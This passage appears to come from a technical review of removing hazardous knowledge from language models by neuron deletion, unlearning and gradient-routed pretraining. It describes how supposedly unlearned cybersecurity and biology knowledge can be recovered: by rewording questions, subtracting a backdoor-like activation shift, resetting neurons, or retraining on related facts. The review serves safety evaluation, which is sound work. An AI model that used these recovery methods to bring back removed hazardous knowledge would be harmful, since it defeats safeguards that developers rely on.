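Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, published another defence of using neurons to interpret models, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Earlier work had mostly examined what makes a neuron activate. Shone and Dunlap also examined what it writes to the residual stream, using the J-lens, an Anthropic tool that translates a neuron's output weights into the words they make more likely. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers.

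Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It activates on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it writes the name "John". Judged only by those inputs, the neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible. An automated description of the neuron, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention "John".

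In the sampled cases, a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when it was moved to most other layers. Both findings support the view that neurons are readable.

Deleting a neuron that writes only one concept can still damage unrelated knowledge. The "John" neuron, for example, contributes to two unrelated facts, so a developer who deletes it to remove knowledge of hacking tools may also weaken the model's knowledge of the Gospels. The 1% figure doesn't show that neurons are safe to delete, because it counts only neurons that write two concepts on the same occasion and leaves out this kind of sharing. To predict the side effects, the developer would have to find every fact that relies on the neuron's output.

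### How many neurons a model needs at once

Five days later, a group posting as inneratom-ai replied to Goodfire with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in only one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, the group calculated how many neurons must stay active on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

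Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed per token rose in all four families of dense models (those without separate experts).

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
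|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The group also questioned the Goodfire figure. Tigges and colleagues reported that their rule keeps 7.8% of the active neurons, but they had left untouched the "shared" expert, which processes every token. Counting that expert raises the figure to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

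Neurons may also look more specialised than they are because the router sends similar tokens to the same expert, so each neuron receives only a narrow range of tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied.

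The reply weakens the claim that models use few neurons at a time, but it provides little evidence about whether each neuron has only one function. A large model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if each had a single, clear function. The group plans to study Cammarata's 90% estimate separately.

For deletion, the number of neurons a model uses matters even if every one of them is readable. In the largest Gemma 3 model, each token needs about 21.5% of the neurons. Two unrelated tokens would have about 61,000 neurons in common even if each used a random set. To remove a topic, a developer therefore has to find the neurons that the topic needs and other text doesn't, which are far fewer than all the neurons the model uses on that topic.

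If superposition is the main cause of sharing, a developer should edit directions rather than neurons and expect small losses in unrelated concepts. If Goodfire is right, the developer can choose neurons by their descriptions, and most of the damage should fall on related subjects. Existing deletion results fit neither view perfectly. Choosing neurons by autoencoder features helped FeatureErase spare unrelated knowledge, but some features in the CRISP study were also mixed.

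### Facts that depend on many neurons

Shone and Dunlap also tested how many neurons they had to change before the model got a fact wrong. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), reports that 15 of the 18 facts they tested took between 44 and 273 neurons. The probability of the right answer declined gradually as they removed more, so no single neuron held the fact.

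Deleting 273 neurons removes about 0.06% of the 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. But removing 1,000 facts at 100 neurons each would delete more than a fifth of them if no two facts shared a neuron. If the facts did share neurons, fewer deletions would be enough, but the model would probably also use the shared neurons for facts the developer wanted to keep.

The neurons behind each fact mostly represented concepts related to it, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but readable. This helps explain why, after they changed the neurons that the model used to recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Borges is also a famous Latin American writer, so he fits the remaining clues.

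A forget score would count this wrong answer as a success, since the model no longer names García Márquez. For a user, it's worse than an admission of ignorance, because nothing in the answer shows that it's wrong. Similarly, a model that has lost one person's phone number might give out a different number, which could belong to someone else. Xinzhiyuan adds that the researchers suspect some ordinary hallucinations arise in the same way, when a model lacks a piece of knowledge and fills the gap with something similar.

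A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Neurons can also be tied to a type of fact. In 2025, Liu and colleagues looked for neurons that serve a particular relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. Disabling the neurons for one relation could also affect the model's recall of facts with other relations. So a developer who wants to remove one country's capital may disable neurons that help the model recall capitals in general, and may also damage its recall of other kinds of facts. A retain set made up only of facts about the same country would miss the damage to other capitals.

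### When other parts take over

Deleting part of a model sometimes reduces its performance by less than that part contributed, because other parts compensate. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. The remaining parts compute something different because they receive a different residual stream, but their weights don't change. Unlike relearning, self-repair requires no further training.

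Normalization alone can produce a little self-repair. Suppose the final vector is (8, 6), where the first entry is the evidence for "Ottawa" and one group of neurons supplied 4 of the 8. Before predicting the next word, the model divides the vector by its root mean square, about 7.1, so the first entry becomes 1.13. If we delete the group, the vector is (4, 6) and its root mean square is 5.1, so the first entry becomes 0.78. The evidence has halved, but its rescaled value has fallen by only 31%. In a real vector with thousands of entries, this effect matters only when the deleted part supplied a large share of the vector's total size.

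A stronger effect occurs if a later part of the model lowers the scores of words that are already likely. Suppose two groups of neurons add 6 and 4 to the score of "Ottawa", and a later neuron subtracts half the total. The score is 5. If we delete the first group, the second still adds 4 and the later neuron subtracts only 2, so the score is 2. The deletion lowers the score by only 3, although the group had been adding 6.

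A spare copy of the same knowledge can produce the same outward result as self-repair. An experimenter can tell the two apart by recording the outputs of the model's remaining parts before and after the deletion. These outputs change with self-repair but stay the same if a spare copy was active all along.

Tests that disable one part of a model at a time will underestimate how much each part matters, as with Qin and colleagues' critical neurons. A developer who finds the target knowledge intact after a small cut may keep deleting, and deleting only a few more neurons can turn too little damage into far too much.

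Compensation can hide side effects too. If another part takes over a deleted neuron's work on ordinary text, the retain score stays high, but the model now depends on that part alone. A second deletion that would have been harmless in the intact model may then do serious damage. Someone who removes several topics in sequence should therefore repeat all the whole-model tests after each removal, even those the model passed last time.

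### Damage that an average hides

A model's retain score can stay stable even when many of its answers change. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues studied this in *As easy as PIE* (2025), using models pruned to save memory. They used BERT, an early transformer, and a BiLSTM, an older type of network, to classify texts from four datasets. They tried eight pruning methods and removed between 20% and 99% of the weights. For each setting, they trained 30 copies from different random starting values and compared the copies' majority answer with that of 30 unpruned models.

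Inputs on which the majority of pruned models disagrees with the majority of unpruned models are called PIEs, for "pruned identified exemplars". In one example, BERT models had to judge whether a sentence about a woman painting a mural implies that a woman is painting. The unpruned models correctly answered that it does, but the pruned ones called the two statements contradictory.

Removing half of BERT's weights with the pruning method that harmed accuracy least overall changed the majority answer on 10% of film reviews and 5% of sentence pairs. Removing 90% changed it on 13% of each. The changes occurred across categories, from the least to the most frequent.

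Tropeano and colleagues emphasise that pruning reduced accuracy much more on PIEs than on the whole dataset. But this follows largely from how they defined PIEs, which include only the inputs where pruning changed the models' majority answer. Suppose the models classify 1,000 reviews as positive or negative, and pruning changes the majority answer on 100 of them. If 55 of those answers were right before pruning and the other 45 are right afterwards, accuracy on the PIEs falls from 55% to 45%. Accuracy on all 1,000 reviews falls by only one percentage point, because the other 900 answers stay the same.

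The affected inputs had traits in common, which the definition doesn't guarantee. They were longer on average and contained more difficult words. They also included a large share of the examples that were hardest for BERT early in training, as measured by the distance between its predictions and the correct labels. Up to 80–100% of the most extreme of these examples were PIEs.

This evidence comes from small classifiers, not chat models, and the pruning wasn't meant to remove specific knowledge. All the methods also included training after pruning, which could have repaired some of the damage. A developer who deletes neurons from a finished model without further training may see more of it. Rare facts also seem vulnerable, as they were in Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit.

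Deletion can also weaken a model's trained refusals, so a model that has lost one dangerous skill may refuse fewer requests for help with others.

### Checking a model after a deletion

Perplexity and a general exam will reveal a broken model, but detecting most of the damage described here takes more specific tests. The developer should save the intact model's answers to all of these tests before deleting anything. It also helps to run the same tests after deleting the same number of randomly chosen neurons, as in a lesion experiment.

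- Have the model write long answers, and run any code it produces. Multiple-choice scores alone can hide a collapse, as they did in OLMo-7B.
- Ask about the subjects closest to the target. After removing virology, these would include immunology and the basic facts about viruses that a nurse needs.
- Look up what the deleted neurons write as well as what activates them, and ask about other facts that use the same words. For the "John" neuron, this would mean asking about the Gospels after removing a password tool.
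- Include rarely mentioned facts, long texts and questions that the intact model only just got right. A small sample can miss such damage. If none of 300 randomly chosen questions shows a new error, the true rate of new errors could still be about 1%.
- Count how many individual answers changed, in either direction, as well as the change in the average.
- Sort the wrong answers about the target into admissions of ignorance, nonsense and plausible falsehoods like "Borges". Then do the same for the retain set, where an increase in plausible falsehoods may be the only sign that a related fact has gone.
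- Repeat the safety tests that the intact model passed, including requests on subjects that have nothing to do with the deletion.

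## Testing whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden

The checks at the end of the previous section detect damage to knowledge the developer wanted to keep. Developers also have to check whether the knowledge they tried to remove is still in the model. A low forget score alone can't show that it is gone.

Researchers use five main kinds of test, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest. A model passes if the removed knowledge doesn't show up.

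| Test | What passing it shows |
|---|---|
| Ask directly | The model doesn't give the answer in ordinary use. |
| Reword the question | It doesn't give the answer to the other wordings that the testers tried. |
| Compare the probabilities of several answers | It doesn't rate the right answer as more likely than the wrong ones. |
| Inspect the model's internals | The testers' tools find no trace of the answer in the activations, and undoing a small part of the change doesn't bring it back. |
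| Train the model further on related facts | Relearning some of the removed facts doesn't bring back the others. |

If a model produces a supposedly deleted fact that it couldn't have guessed or picked up during the test, the fact was still in the weights. Failure to produce the fact is weaker evidence that it is gone, because a better test might still bring it out.

Most of the evidence comes from studies that tried to remove knowledge by training the model further. Only one of the studies below deleted neurons, so some of the results may not hold for deletion.

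### Rewording the questions

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft compared six unlearning methods on Llama 3.2 3B in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). They used TOFU, a dataset of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They trained the model on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make it forget two, ten or twenty of the authors.

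None of the six methods deletes weights. Two only add material to the prompt, and they hardly worked with twenty authors. The other four train the model further: RMU, NPO, SimNPO (a simpler version of NPO), and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers.

The standard score for this dataset, Forget Quality, compares the unlearned model with one that never learned about the authors. It is the p-value of a statistical test on the probabilities the two models assign to right and wrong answers, so a score near 1 means the test found almost no difference. Three of the four training methods scored above 0.9 when used to make a model forget two authors.

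The researchers then used another language model to write questions about those two authors in eight styles, including role play, hypothetical questions and multiple choice. When a question failed, the model reworded it and tried again. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak. The table shows the percentage of the 40 questions that produced a leak.

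| Method | Forget Quality | Direct style (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Average of all eight styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5 | 47.5 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0 | 45.0 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 84.3 |

Without any unlearning, the average was 87.5%, so the four methods lowered it by only 3 to 15 points. Most of this leakage doesn't depend on clever wording, because even the direct style, the closest to an ordinary question, produced leaks about 80% of the time. A model can evidently have a high Forget Quality and still give the answers. With only 40 questions, the statistical test behind Forget Quality can also miss fairly large differences.

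The true leakage is probably lower than these figures. A person checked ten of the judge's decisions and found three errors. The judge had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak. Repeated attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. One published leak is that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name. Testing a model that had never learned about the two authors would show how much of the leakage is guesswork, but Gupta and colleagues compare their leak rates with the original model's instead.

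Translated questions recovered much less knowledge. The researchers asked the 40 questions in seven languages without any special prompting, and only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. But they scored these answers differently, by counting the words each one shared with the reference, so a correct answer in Arabic or Japanese script could score zero unless someone translated it first. The leak rate was zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and highest for German, at 10%.

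*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) tested seven methods on the same 40 questions. When the conversation already contained other facts about the author, a model unlearned with SimNPO gave answers that overlapped with the correct ones slightly more than the original model's did (0.544 compared with 0.529, where 1 is a perfect match). Two other methods, EASE and ULD, withstood the same test. Both adjust the scores of possible next words while the model runs, without needing to change the weights that hold the knowledge. A model can therefore pass a test of reworded questions even though its weights still hold everything it learned.

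### Comparing the probabilities of the answers

A model that answers "A" to every four-option question scores about 25%, whatever knowledge it retains. A tester can instead ignore the letters and calculate the probability the model gives to the text of each option. Suppose an unlearned model always answers "A" when asked for the capital of Canada, but gives "Toronto" a probability of 2%, "Ottawa" 6%, and "Montreal" and "Vancouver" 1% each. The model still ranks the right answer first, although it never chooses that answer's letter.

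Shone and Dunlap applied this test in the second of their two posts of November 2026, using publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity material in WMDP. 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) reports that they tested 23 models on 1,987 questions, and that some models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter. It also reports that 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

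Random ranking would put the right answer first only about a quarter of the time. But a model can also rank an option higher because of its wording, even without knowledge of the answer, as with the WMDP questions whose right option was the longest. So the best comparison would be a model that never learned the material. The other nine models may have lost more of their knowledge, or the ranking may have failed to reveal it.

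This test works equally well after a deletion because it needs only the model's outputs. It would be particularly useful after edits such as PISCES, which often left models able to recognise answers they no longer produced.

### Looking inside the model

Shone and Dunlap also looked for the reason why the right answers no longer came out, and found two mechanisms.

In some models, text about cybersecurity shifts the activations and makes the rest of the computation go wrong, though the models process text on other subjects normally. The post compares this to a backdoor, in which a particular phrase triggers a planted behaviour. According to Xinzhiyuan, the methods that looked most successful by the ordinary letter scores worked this way.

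The shift goes largely in one direction, so the researchers could subtract it. When they did this for two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction, the same for every question, can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. An earlier post, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, had already recovered a large part of a model's hazardous knowledge by removing one direction from its residual stream.

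In the other mechanism, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it just before the output. Shone and Dunlap found this with four methods: NPO, SimNPO, gradient ascent (which trains the model to predict the forget set badly) and TAR (which is designed to resist further training). Training had amplified the activations of neurons that are active on all kinds of text by 3 to 50 times, or up to hundreds of times with TAR. In a few of the unlearned models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers the top prediction again.

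These mechanisms don't carry over directly to deletion. Setting a neuron's weights to zero turns it off, so it can't become 50 times more active. But deleting neurons in the last few layers could have a similar effect to blocking, because earlier layers would still compute the answer and only the final step would be missing. Someone testing a deletion should therefore check whether the right answer becomes likely partway through the model.

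Resetting neurons is less informative after a deletion. If a developer deletes the only neurons that hold a fact, the model loses the fact, but restoring those neurons brings it back. Recovering the fact this way therefore doesn't show that the damaged model still had it.

Internal tests can also miss knowledge that is still there. A common test uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from a model's activations. Deeb and Roger note that probes get low accuracy on models unlearned with RMU, yet some prompts still make those models reveal the knowledge. If unlearning disrupts the activations whenever the topic comes up, they contain little that a probe can use. The order of the tests from weaker to stronger is therefore only approximate, and a model that passes a stronger test should still be given the weaker ones.

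### Training on some facts and testing on others

Retraining a model on the facts it was supposed to forget is a poor test, because the training can teach it those facts again. In 2024, Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on the others. Suppose a developer has made a model forget the dates of several hundred unrelated events. A tester retrains it on most of those dates, then asks for the rest. The model can't work out the remaining dates from the ones it was retrained on, so if it gets them right, they must still have been in the weights.

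The test works because much unlearning teaches the model a general response to a topic, such as getting every date wrong. Further training on some of the dates reverses that response for the others too.

They used three sets of facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training: years of major twentieth-century events, subjects from MMLU, and WMDP questions chosen to have little overlap. They divided each set into five groups of 157 facts, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on random wrong answers, and gradient difference (GradDiff). They used plain text for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for testing, so that the results wouldn't depend on one format.

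Training on the four groups might also improve a model's general ability to answer such questions. To allow for that, Deeb and Roger gave the original model the same training and calculated

Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after training / accuracy of the original model after training

Both accuracies are for the held-back group. For all three methods, the recovery rate was at least 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When the researchers applied RMU strongly enough to lower accuracy on retained material to 25%, they still recovered the forgotten years.

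The recovery rate overstates a partial recovery because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores about 70%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, it has regained 45 of 55 points, or 82%. A model that had lost all the tested knowledge and was only guessing would still have a recovery rate of 31%.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could find knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model random birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays while changing only the second half, so the original information in the first half stayed untouched. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%. After they trained the model on some of the unlearned birthdays, its accuracy on the others rose to 83%.

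The results differed when the model had learned the birthdays in a short extra round of training and the researchers then unlearned them without freezing any layers. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods were below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same recovery training, so those two methods may have left little of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short extra round of training changes a model only superficially and is easier to reverse. Experiments with invented authors or phone numbers may therefore also overstate how well unlearning works.

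Passing the test doesn't prove removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some of the facts might not bring back the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills, because a skill like programming can't be divided into two halves so independent that practising one doesn't help with the other. If a skill returns with training after a developer tries to remove it, the model could have either recovered it or learned it again, and only the speed of its return gives a hint about which happened.

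The test measures what the weights still contain, so it also applies to deletion, but the 88% figure doesn't, because it describes three methods that train the model. A deletion may leave no general response for the test's training to reverse. If the deletion cut one route to the facts and left copies elsewhere, that training would have to make the model use those copies.

Some methods have done better in smaller tests. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) introduces TRU, another method that trains the model, and tests it on WMDP biology. Its unlearning score fell from 7.01 to 6.56 after training on 15 examples, and to 6.62 after three rounds on five examples. Deeb and Roger trained their models on 628 facts. They point out that a small test can only show whether a small amount of training brings the knowledge back, so training on more examples might still undo TRU's unlearning.

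### Reading the knowledge from the weights

Nobody can look at a large model's weights and list the facts in them, so Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied networks small enough that they could do this. Each network has two layers and learns a logical formula made of clauses. One clause might require inputs 1, 8, 13 and 14 to all be on, and the network should answer "yes" if the inputs satisfy at least one clause. A neuron that detects a clause has clearly larger weights for that clause's inputs, so a researcher can read the clauses from the weights.

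Researchers made networks forget one clause in three ways. Gradient ascent trained the network to get that clause wrong. The task vector method trained a copy to get better at the clause, then changed the original's weights by the same amount in the opposite direction. Distillation trained a student network to imitate the original on data without the clause. They adjusted each method until the network no longer recognised the clause but still recognised the others.

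Kodama and colleagues used cosine distance to measure how much each method changed the direction of the weights for the clause. The distance is 0 if the direction is unchanged and 1 if the new direction is at right angles to the old one. It was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent, at most 0.017 after the task vector method, and about 1 after distillation. The first two methods had stopped the network from responding to the clause but left the direction of its weights almost unchanged.

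The researchers then trained the networks for up to 60 more passes over the data. The table shows the median number of passes before a network again recognised 80% of the examples of the forgotten clause.

| Method | Trained on the forgotten clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained only on the other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of networks never did) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never did) |
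| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

Training on the other clauses couldn't have taught the network the missing one, so that clause must have survived in the weights. During this training, the weights moved in almost exactly the opposite direction from their movement during unlearning, which would rarely happen through random drift. Kodama and colleagues suggest that relearning the other clauses also restores features those clauses share with the forgotten one.

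The distance of 1 after distillation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a new network may arrange all of its clauses differently, including those it should keep. It is more convincing that the distilled networks didn't recover the clause when they trained on other clauses. But they also failed to learn it from data that contained every clause, though they could learn it when they trained on it alone. Slow relearning therefore doesn't always mean that a network has lost more knowledge. The new arrangement may have left little room for another clause.

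None of the three methods deletes neurons, and Kodama and colleagues don't yet know how far their results apply to large models. But in their networks, a very small change in the weights can cause a complete loss of response, and further training that looks harmless can reverse that loss. A similar study could check directly whether other neurons still represent a clause after it is deleted.

### Relearning after a deletion

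Of these studies, only Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, removed neurons by setting their weights to zero. They trained small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked all of a model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the model on the original task.

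They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, F1 fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the deletion. It recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight.

The study also found that after retraining, neurons in earlier layers responded more to place names, which had mostly involved neurons in later layers. The neurons that came to represent place names had often responded to related concepts before, and they still partly did, so a single neuron could respond to a mixture of old and new concepts. Leaving related concepts in place may therefore make a deleted concept easier to relearn. Suslik and colleagues similarly found that editing a concept's leftover traces in token embeddings made relearning less effective.

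The concept's quick return doesn't show that the deletion had only hidden it, because the retraining data contained labelled place names and could have taught it again. Deleting half the neurons is also far from precise. In DistilGPT2, deleting a random half lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than deleting the half that Lo and colleagues had chosen caused. The chosen neurons were evidently not the ones this model needed most for the task. After the random deletion, eight passes of retraining brought F1 to 0.453, slightly above its original value.

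A better test of a deletion would combine this study with Deeb and Roger's design. The tester would train the damaged model on some of the removed facts, test it on unrelated ones, and give the same training to the intact model and to a model that never learned any of them. Suppose the damaged model then scores 60%, the intact model 72%, and the model that never learned the facts 30%. The share of the knowledge that came back is

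(60 − 30) / (72 − 30) = 71%

The simple recovery rate would be 60/72, or 83%, because it also counts what any model could guess or learn from the training.

Training a model that never saw the facts takes little compute if the facts are invented and a great deal if they are real. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran part of this test on PISCES, and relearning restored about two-thirds of Llama 3.1 8B's original accuracy. They had no model that had never learned the concepts to compare against, so some of that accuracy could come from guesswork or new learning. But relearning restored far more after RMU in the same model, so at least part of the difference probably reflects how much knowledge each method left behind.

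## Training a model so that knowledge can be cut out later

Removing knowledge from a finished model is hard because ordinary training spreads it over weights the model also uses for other things. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can choose which weights will store knowledge of a particular topic. They let text on that topic change mainly those weights, then delete them when training ends, without having to search for the right neurons.

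### Sending each text to its own weights

In the forward pass of a training step, the model predicts the next tokens of some text. In the backward pass, the training program computes each weight's gradient from the errors and changes the weight accordingly. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) leaves the forward pass unchanged and multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. A 1 in the mask lets a gradient through, and a 0 blocks it. The whole model can then help to predict text about viruses, while only the part whose gradients get through learns from it.

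To remove knowledge this way, they follow three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the forget set, weaken, block or even reverse the changes to the original parts of those layers, so that the new neurons do the learning.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

They tested gradient routing on a 28-million-weight model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, a fifth of the total. The obvious alternative is data filtering, which leaves those stories out of the training data. When every story was correctly labelled, filtering left the model hardest to retrain on the forget set, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after allowing for its general loss of quality. When some of the forget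 stories had no label, gradient routing removed more knowledge than filtering did, though it also left the model somewhat worse at predicting the other stories.

### Why unlabelled text can end up in the marked part

Cloud and colleagues propose that the marked part of the model absorbs much of the content of an unlabelled story about a forest, even though the story can change every weight. Labelled text has already taught the marked neurons about forests, and these neurons are also active in the forward pass on unlabelled text. They make the model's errors smaller, which leaves less for the other weights to learn.

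Suppose the model's score for the right word in a text about viruses is g + m, where g is a general weight and m is a marked one. The score should be 8, and both weights start at 0. Each training text adds half of the remaining shortfall to every weight it is allowed to change.

| Text about viruses | Missing before | Change in g | Change in m | g and m afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 8 | blocked | +4 | 0 and 4 |
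| Labelled | 4 | blocked | +2 | 0 and 6 |
| Labelled | 2 | blocked | +1 | 0 and 7 |
| Unlabelled | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 and 7.5 |

Deleting m leaves a score of 0.5. If a developer had instead filtered out the three labelled texts and trained only on the unlabelled one, g would have risen to 4. With routing, g would also have reached 4 if the unlabelled text had come first.

Cloud and colleagues saw a similar effect with related words. In a model with 303 million weights, they routed only the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

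Researchers routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting these neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of repair on web text and up to 20 steps of retraining on two biology passages, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the biology figure, so the model had lost more than those words. However, retraining on two passages is a very weak attempt to recover the deleted knowledge.

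### Selective Gradient Masking

Cloud and colleagues block the gradient at a neuron's activation. This also stops the gradient from reaching earlier weights through that neuron, and it leaves the neuron's output weights free to change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid both problems with Selective Gradient Masking. They calculate all the gradients as usual, then set those of the general weights to zero before the update. They mark attention heads as well as neurons, in every layer, and use three rules.

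| Text | Marked weights in the forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic | On | Marked only |
| Unlabelled | On | All |
| Labelled as general | Set to zero | General only |

The last rule makes the general weights practise without the marked ones, so the later deletion does less harm.

To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons for Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the general weights. With filtering, all of it would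 have leaked. The leak was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights. Filtering removed Spanish as well as this method did only when every Spanish story had a label, but it usually left the model better at English.

The researchers hid those labels artificially. For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's topic classifier to label the biology articles. An article labelled as medicine or geography can still contain biology. They compared masking against a narrow filter, which drops only the biology articles, and a broad filter, which also drops articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

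The table converts losses into training compute. A figure of 38% means the model predicts those articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 38% less compute. A negative figure means it does better than the unfiltered model. The last column shows how many million biology tokens it took to bring the model back to the unfiltered model's loss on biology.

| Method | Biology (%) | Related subjects (%) | Other subjects (%) | Retraining needed |
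|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95 | 7 | −10 | 85 |
| Broad filter | 96 | 67 | −15 | 92 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99 | 38 | 5 | 92 |
| RMU on the finished model | – | – | – | 13 |

Restoring biology knowledge took seven times as much retraining after masking as after RMU. Filtering did about as well as masking on this measure. The filtered models improved on other subjects because they were trained with the same compute on more articles about those subjects.

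The masked model was slightly worse in general, which could slow any retraining. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with earlier copies of the filtered models that were as weak as the masked model on other subjects. In that comparison, masking resisted retraining about as well as the narrow filter did.

They also tested the model's biology knowledge before the deletion, since a developer might want to offer the full version to vetted researchers. That knowledge was poor, with a compute penalty of 85%, presumably because nearly all of it had to be stored in so few weights. Marking more neurons and letting biology text change some shared weights made the full version more useful, reducing the penalty to 30%, but the removal was less complete, with a penalty of 88% after the deletion.

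### Sixteen models from one training run

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) is designed to provide such versions. Researchers at the technology company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic and published it in July 2026. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add four small groups of neurons, called modules, to the feed-forward block of every layer. One is for virology, one for cybersecurity, one for nuclear physics, and one for Lisp, a programming language that stands in for specialised code. The block's output is

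h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m₅E₅(h_in)

where E₁ is the ordinary block, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four switches, the developer gets 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Filtering would take 16 training runs to produce them.

On virology text, the ordinary weights and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module, but it updates the ordinary weights on only a set share of the text, which was half in the main experiment. On general text, training always updates the ordinary weights and occasionally switches on a random module as well, so that the model learns to work with modules on or off.

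Roland and colleagues score the results by compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means an ordinary model reached the same loss after 60% of its training. The results below are for a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the removable knowledge. "LoRA" here means training on general stories only and then adding a LoRA adapter for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.

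| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

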